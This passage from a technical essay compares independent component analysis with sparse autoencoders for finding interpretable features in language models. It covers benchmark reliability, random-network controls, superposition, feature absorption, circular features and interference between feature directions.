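The audit also does not show that an ICA stage during training would help. If anything, readable directions in an ordinary network weaken the case for one, because a linear transformation can recover them after training. That transformation does, however, leave the network's own units as polysemantic as before.

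### Simple components are easier to label

Many of the labels are simple. Of the 150 components, 54 responded mainly to a particular word or token, and another 11 to surface features such as a word's first letter. Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text a component needs. They fed the model only the last token of an example, then the last two, and so on, stopping when the component was again among the 15 strongest with the same sign or when they reached 11 tokens. They averaged this length over each component's examples, typically about 20.

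Components with higher kurtosis needed less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The "After" component has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needed only one token. A Gemma component that responds when a text refers back to one of two alternatives has an excess kurtosis of 9.8 and needed 8.6 tokens on average.

ICA may succeed partly because it searches for non-Gaussian directions, which may favour features that are interpretable because they are simple. A direction that responds to one rare word is very non-Gaussian, like an edge filter for images, and is also easy to describe. But ICA also found components that needed more context. These were common in the later layers, and those that needed the most context were often concentrated in the middle layers.

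A paragraph that uses the word "bank" four times shows how context changes the components. In the embedding layer, where each token has a fixed vector, all four occurrences have the same components, including "Bank, Mortgage" and "Letter B". In the later layers of GPT-2, the bank where someone deposits a cheque activates financial components, while the grassy bank by a river activates components for water, places and body movements. The fourth occurrence, a bank of earth, still activates financial components. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and at that point the paragraph had just mentioned a bank with accounts and vaults but had not yet mentioned the earth.

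### Independent components of word embeddings

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira had already applied ICA to word embeddings in *Discovering universal geometry in embeddings with ICA* (2023). *ICA Lens* cites it among the studies that recovered interpretable components.

Liu and Han also ran ICA on the embeddings of their three models, using every token in the vocabulary (about 250,000 vectors for Qwen). The results show in more detail than the vector arithmetic in the first section how "king" and "queen" are related. Both words activate a component labelled "Royal". "Queen" also strongly activates "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", while the other leading components of "king" concern the letter K, the form of the word and how common it is. No male component is among the strongest for "king". Subtracting one vector from the other would combine all these differences into a single direction and hide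 this asymmetry in gender.

A language model's features do not have to match the concepts a person would list. The components for letters, for example, are easy to recognise once found, but a researcher who looked only for royalty and gender would have missed them.

### Probing and intervention

Liu and Han then compared ICA with public SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. They split each component into a positive and a negative side so a classifier could use either. In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with the SAEs on all three models and consistently better than PCA. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also beat SAEs with smaller dictionaries, so its compactness alone does not explain the result.

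In TPP, ICA did better than the SAEs when the researchers removed a small or medium number of features. When they removed many, the SAEs matched or outperformed ICA. Dictionary size probably explains much of this. In a layer with 2,000 ICA components, and therefore 4,000 sides, removing 500 sides removes 12.5% of the basis, which is bound to disturb other concepts. Removing 500 features from a dictionary of 16,000 SAE features removes only about 3%.

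However, TPP is disputed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the same SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 features removed, the score averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. A difference between two single runs would have to exceed about 0.08 to be reliable, which is almost as large as the average score.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features. When he removed ten features, the TPP score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. With 500 removed, the correlation rose to 0.60. But it was even higher, at 0.71, when he calculated TPP for rare features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn. A valid measure should show no correlation for those features. On a real language model, TPP scores with 50 or more features removed fell as the SAEs trained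 for longer. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP.

His tests used SAEs, not ICA, so they do not prove that ICA's lead in TPP is false. The lead appeared in all three models, so it is less likely to be noise. But averaging over more runs cannot correct a metric that measures the wrong property, and Liu and Han themselves advise against relying on TPP alone. The lead is therefore weak evidence that ICA separates concepts better.

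Sparse probing passed Chanin's tests more convincingly. On the synthetic data, its single-feature scores correlated with recovery of the true directions at 0.49 to 0.76, depending on k. However, probing scores are less useful for distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. With 16 features, accuracy was above 99% for almost every SAE, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. ICA and SAEs could therefore get similar probing scores and still differ considerably in quality.

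### Do the two methods find the same features?

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE feature in the same layer with the closest direction. Most of these matches had a moderate cosine similarity. In a sample from the labelled components, the match for GPT-2's "After" component had a cosine of 0.44 and was the most active SAE feature on that component's top example. The weakest Gemma match in the sample had a cosine of 0.09 and was inactive on its component's top example. The nearest of 16,000 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have about the same cosine.

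SAE and ICA features also differ in how their activations change across a sentence. In a sentence about withdrawing money from a bank, the strongest SAE features mostly peaked at one token or a short span. Several ICA components varied more smoothly, and one stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". ICA has no penalty that pushes small activations to zero, which may explain the difference.

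The comparison also exposed some poor labels for SAE features. A public website labeled one Gemma feature as positive affirmations and encouragement. Its activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's enthusiasm for books, travel and beauty, 77.0 when Liu and Han changed the woman to a man, and 40.75 on a sentence about a man's enthusiasm for cars and football. The activation evidently depends on gender and topic, neither of which is in the label.

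*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that it remains open whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or an underestimated method. That seems right for models of this size. Larger models may store many more features per dimension, which would make ICA's limit of d components more serious.

### Untrained networks can score just as well

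A high interpretability score may also reflect the input data rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then explained 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the explanations by fuzzing.

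In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, so the scores separated trained from random models less well at larger sizes. A separate control gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, which removed any consistent link between the text and the activations. The scores then fell almost to chance. Fuzzing therefore detects whether features follow the text, but it often fails to detect whether training produced them.

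Heap and colleagues found that a different measure, the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, did separate the trained models from the random ones. This entropy is zero if a feature responds to only one token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Many of the random models' features responded to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain but uninformative about what a network has learned.

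Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure already present in language. For a single linear layer, the argument also applies to ICA. If the input is x = As, with independent sources s, a random matrix W turns it into WAs. If W is invertible, this is another mixture of the same sources, and ICA can recover them as well as it can from x. A random layer could therefore have interpretable independent components that all came from the input.

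Heap and colleagues tested only SAE features, so we do not know how ICA components of a random transformer would score. In vision, Klindt and colleagues similarly found that k-means directions were more interpretable than single units even before training. A comparison with a random transformer would be particularly useful for the 65 components in *ICA Lens* that respond to words or surface features, since a random network could plausibly produce many of them. It is less likely to produce a component that responds when a text refers back to one of two alternatives, because that depends on a relation between several words.

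## Where the independence assumption fails in large language models

A large language model learns from unlabelled text before anyone trains it for a particular task, so its training resembles the two-stage proposal. But its first stage rewards accurate prediction of the next token rather than independence, and prediction relies on dependence between tokens. If every token were independent of the tokens before it, a model could only learn how common each token is.

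ICA is guaranteed to recover a layer's features only if they are independent and no more numerous than the layer's dimensions. Both conditions probably fail in language models, although *ICA Lens* showed that ICA can still find readable directions in their activations.

### What next-token prediction can recover

Liu, Gong and colleagues (*I Predict Therefore I Am*, 2025) proved a result for language models that resembles the theorem on classifiers. They assume that discrete concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context x and the next token y. They also assume that x and y are independent given c, but they allow the concepts to depend on one another in any way.

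The model's prediction depends on f(x), its final hidden vector for the context. Under the theorem's conditions,

f(x) ≈ A[log p(cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

where the bracketed vector has one entry for every possible combination of concept values, A is a matrix and b is a constant. The argument starts from Bayes' rule. For any combination c,

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

If we average over combinations with weights p(c | y), the first term on the right becomes a linear function of the bracketed vector, the second depends only on the token, and the third is an error term. Liu and colleagues subtract one token's equation from another's, and under their conditions the error terms nearly cancel. They also need the token vectors to be varied enough to determine f(x) from these differences.

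For the errors to cancel, the context and the next token together must almost determine the concepts, and replacing one token with another must hardly change what we would infer about the concepts. This second condition looks very restrictive. Suppose the replacement changes log p(c | x, y) by at most δ for every combination. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the two tokens then differ by at most 2δ between any two contexts. With δ = 0.1, the odds could change by at most 22%, but the odds of "Paris" against "Tokyo" vary far more in real text. Liu and colleagues intend the condition to cover only the combinations relevant to the tokens, which weakens it but makes it hard to check.

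Even if the formula held exactly, the concepts would remain mixed. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, while a hidden layer has at most thousands of dimensions, so A is generally not invertible. ICA may also fail to separate the concepts, because the theorem allows them to be dependent. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) instead favors sparse solutions, and reports that 12 versions of this method extracted meaningful concepts from several language models.

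Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of their theorem with 27 concepts, each represented by pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. For each concept, they computed the difference between the representations of the paired texts and trained a linear classifier. In the Llama and Pythia model families, each classifier's weights aligned with the difference for its own concept and not with the others. This is weak evidence for the theorem because the classifiers and the differences came from the same pairs, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

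They also used these classifiers to assess four kinds of SAE. For each concept, they found the SAE feature that best matched the classifier's estimated probability. For every kind, the average correlation was below 0.8, where 1 would mean perfect recovery. The SAE with the highest average had an extra component designed to capture relationships among concepts, which suggests that sparsity alone does not fully separate the concepts.

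### More features than dimensions

In the toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues, the input x contains n features. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuilds them:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. With five features and two dimensions, which features the network stores, and how, depends on how sparse they are. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. When each is zero 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each is zero 90% of the time, it stores all five in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

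Without the ReLU, storing extra features never helps, because the interference adds more error than the extra features remove. The ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active. The table shows this for the three vectors from the previous section, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with b = 0 and every active feature equal to 1.

| Active features | Projections onto the three vectors | After the ReLU |
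|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The code is exact when one feature is active, but it halves the values when two are active and loses them all when three are. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, about 95% of the inputs with any active feature have only one, so these failures are rare.

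No linear method can isolate any of the three features. Their vectors add up to zero, so a linear readout that gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second must give −1 for the third, which means it computes s₁ − s₃. ICA returns two linear readouts, and each responds to at least two of the three features, so ICA cannot recover even two of the features correctly. The two readouts also always share at least one feature. If the features are independent and non-Gaussian, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem therefore implies that the readouts cannot be independent.

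Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of their toy model's behavior carries over to real networks. But the argument against linear readouts does not depend on the details of their model, because it requires only that a network represent more features than it has dimensions.

### Concepts that occur together

Unlike the features in that example, concepts in text are often dependent. Elhage and colleagues also trained their toy model on dependent features. When features always activated together, the model usually gave them perpendicular directions. If there was no room for that, it placed them side by side, so that each mostly strengthened a feature that was active anyway. It tended to give opposite directions to features that never activated together.

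When the model had very few dimensions for its features, it merged two correlated features a and b into (a + b)/√2 and discarded their difference. With three such pairs in two dimensions, it kept all the features separate when each pair was active at most about 5% of the time, but merged all three pairs when they were active about 25% to 50% of the time. After a merger, neither ICA nor an SAE can recover the original features from that layer, because the layer no longer stores the difference between them.

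Concepts also form hierarchies. Suppose 2% of texts mention dogs and 0.5% mention poodles. Every text about a poodle is also about a dog, so the two concepts occur together 50 times as often as they would if they were independent. A sparsity penalty may then favour a misleading code. If "dog" and "poodle" have perpendicular directions of length one and both have strength 1, separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single feature along their sum adds only √2, about 1.41. An SAE can therefore reduce its penalty by using a combined feature for poodles and switching off its "dog" feature, which researchers call feature absorption. Someone who relied on the "dog" feature to find every text about dogs would miss the texts about poodles.

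### Concepts that persist through a text

Dependence also extends over time, since a topic usually lasts for several sentences. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that SAEs ignore this. The objective adds up one term per token, so shuffling the tokens would not change it. In Bayesian terms, an SAE that penalises each code zₜ by λR(zₜ) looks for the most probable codes under the prior

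P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ ∏ₜ exp(−λR(zₜ)).

This product assumes that codes at different positions are independent and have the same distribution, including the same typical number of active features. Standard ICA also ignores token order, whereas time-contrastive learning uses changes over time to identify the sources.

In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that activations occupied more dimensions later in a text, and that the correlation between nearby activations depended on their position. A linear combination of the previous 500 tokens' activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

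An SAE's prior is only a preference, so its codes may still be correlated over time if fitting the data requires it. But many SAEs also have a fixed limit of K active features per token. Lubana and colleagues proved that if the activations vary locally in K or more dimensions, an accurate SAE must use different sets of features for some neighbouring points. A smooth change in the model's activations can then look like a series of unrelated features switching on and off.

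Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that an attention mechanism predicts from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder. Only the remainder has to be independent over time. When they trained it on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed new activations about as accurately as SAEs did.

They then separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing signals and measured how similar each code was to both, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

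| Code | Similarity to slow signal | Similarity to fast signal |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of SAE | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predicted part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Sparse remainder | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In 50 stories written by GPT-5, the predicted part was much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. SAE codes showed little similarity even within an event. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, grouping tokens by their predicted parts matched the correct reading, while grouping them by SAE codes matched the misleading one.

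These results are good evidence that SAEs miss some context that a language model represents. However, the similarity to the slow signal is partly built in, because combining many earlier tokens produces a smooth code. The predicted part explained only 11% to 17% of the variance by itself, while the sparse remainder explained 64% to 66%. Most of the variation is therefore in the part that still relies on the usual assumptions, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even the remainder may be dependent over time.

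### Features that need several dimensions

Language models represent some concepts with more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) reports that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in separate circles, each in order. Mistral 7B has similar circles for days and months.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" defines a feature with several dimensions as reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into two simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might form a reducible feature because they are independent. A set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, might be reducible because only one breed is active at a time.

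A circular representation of the days of the week is irreducible, so it cannot be split into independent one-dimensional features. If the seven days are equally common and equally spaced around the circle, the two coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent, because the value of one limits the possible values of the other. Rotating the axes does not remove this dependence. The excess kurtosis is the same at every angle, so it gives ICA no preferred axes. Any pair of axes ICA returned would also be hard to label, because a single coordinate cannot clearly distinguish all seven days.

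An SAE has a different problem with circles. Two dictionary directions are enough to span the plane, but both would often have to be active at once, so the sparsity penalty favours many directions around the circle, with fewer active at a time. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped SAE directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and tested whether the result was reducible. They did this by rotating each candidate plane and estimating the mutual information between its axes at every angle. For the days of the week, the lowest estimate across all angles was higher than in typical groups.

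A circle suits calculations such as "four days after Friday" because adding days corresponds to turning through an angle. Engels and colleagues changed the circular representations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during such tasks, and the results supported the view that the models use the circles to calculate the answer. This makes it less likely that the circles are just an effect of how the researchers plotted the data. Days and months are unusually regular, though, and we cannot tell from these cases how many of a model's features have several dimensions.

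Their proposal replaces independent directions with small groups of dimensions. Dimensions within a group can depend on each other, but the groups must be independent. The pools in the video-frame network of Le and colleagues had a similar structure. Concepts such as "dog" and "poodle" would still violate independence between groups unless a researcher put both in the same group.

### No unique list of features

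If a language model had one correct list of basic features, a good method should find the same list each time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs do this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features in the smaller SAE, but others improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

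Larger SAE dictionaries capture features that smaller ones leave out, but they also tend to contain features that are not basic. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. Many of these directions were combinations of directions resembling the features of a smaller SAE. For instance, a feature for a particular physicist might break down into features for science, a country and fame. Neither a small nor a large dictionary therefore provides a complete list of indivisible features.

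Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights often learned substantially different features. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists this instability among the known failure modes of SAEs. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe a real pattern, since its absence from another run does not show that the model lacks the pattern.

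Mathematical results on sparse coding help explain the ambiguity. *Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) notes that sparse coding's guarantees are strongest when the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular. When directions overlap heavily, different combinations can produce the same activation. For example, a dictionary with directions for "dog", "poodle" and their sum can represent a poodle with the first two directions or with the sum alone.

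In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that some features recurred across models, and took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model. This is compatible with features varying between training runs if SAEs reliably find some prominent features and divide up the rest differently each time.

### When approximate independence may be enough

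A method can be useful even if its theory is imperfect and its answer is not unique. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. A researcher who wants to detect or change one concept may need only a direction that has very little effect on other concepts.

Miller and colleagues studied how much this depends on overlap between directions. Suppose that an activation is a weighted sum of d features with directions of length one, and that we change one feature by δ. Its projection onto another feature's direction then changes by δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The researchers proved that the expected error in the output after such a change has an upper bound. Under further assumptions about the features, the bound is proportional to

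(d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²),

where μ is the average squared cosine between different directions, K is the number of active features and σ² is their variance.

This interference cannot disappear if there are more features than dimensions. A standard bound that Miller and colleagues cite implies that (d − 1)μ is at least d/m − 1 in m dimensions. Their SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, so the minimum is about 27. Even in the best arrangement, changing one feature's activation therefore produces many small changes elsewhere. The typical cosine between feature directions is only about 0.02, and an SAE's limit on active features can remove most of these small changes. But the remaining effects may matter for a model as a whole. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider the corresponding interference in a model's weights a central obstacle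 to explaining its behaviour in general, rather than on one example.

To reduce overlap between an SAE's feature directions, Miller and colleagues retrained it with a penalty on their squared cosines. They inserted it after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical problems. They found 12 features for men's names and, in each of 30 word problems, replaced each name's feature with each of the other 11 in turn, giving 3,960 tests.

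With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without the penalty. Accuracy on the mathematics did not change significantly. The rest of the answer also stayed slightly closer to the original, with the average share of the original text kept in the same order rising from 76.3% to 77.3%. That share was lower with the two weaker penalties, at 74.6% and 73.0%.

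This is good evidence that less overlap can make it easier to swap one name for another. It is weaker evidence that the swap leaves everything else unchanged, because a person's name does not affect the arithmetic. A harder test would change a quantity and check that only the steps that depend on it changed.

Features with perpendicular directions can still be statistically dependent in ordinary text. "Dog" and "poodle" can have perpendicular directions even though every poodle is a dog. For changing a single feature, perpendicularity may matter more than independence, because it lets a researcher turn down "poodle" while leaving "dog" in place.

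### Building structure in during training

The original proposal shapes a network's features during training, whereas SAEs and ICA analyse them afterwards. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time trying to train language models without superposition by making the activations sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

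A model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, illustrates the failure. Only one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token perfectly, but in the other cases it can do no better than split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions because it divides the cases more evenly and so carries more information.

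Requiring independence would not solve this problem. Suppose we add a second neuron, so that one fires for A and B and the other for A and C. Each fires half the time, and all four combinations are equally common, so the neurons are exactly independent. Together they identify the feature, so the loss can fall almost to zero, but both are polysemantic. If one neuron fired only for A and the other only for B, both would be monosemantic, but they would be dependent and the loss would be higher, at ½ ln 2, or about 0.35.

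Another option is to make the connections sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, leaving only the circuit of units and connections that carries it out. These circuits were much smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on text prediction, and people could often recognise what their parts did.

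At a given model size, removing more connections made the circuits easier to understand but worsened the model's predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than in commonly used language models. Their method does not require independent features, so its success supports looking for simple connections rather than independent features.

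### Correct outputs from disorganised features

Kumar and colleagues (2025) question whether good performance implies well-organised features. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis holds that ordinary training can produce a network that gives the right outputs through a disorganised internal process. Fractured means separate parts of the network handle what should be a single rule, for example by drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face without using the symmetry. Entangled means properties that should be separate affect one another.

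Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture by computing a colour from each pixel's coordinates. Some came from an evolutionary search in which people repeatedly selected pictures they liked. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. Changing one weight in an evolved network could alter the picture in a meaningful way, such as opening a mouth. Similar changes in the trained networks mostly distorted the picture.

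The comparison shows that identical outputs can come from very different internal structures, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. A network that draws a single picture gains little from learning a general rule, whereas a language model encounters the same rule in many texts and may save capacity by learning it once. People had also guided the evolved small networks, but not the others, through many intermediate pictures.

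If the hypothesis does apply to language models, penalising dependence would probably not repair the fractures. Two units might apply the same rule, each on a different 1% of inputs. They would never be active together, but their mutual information would be only about 0.0001 nats, so merging them would barely reduce the penalty.
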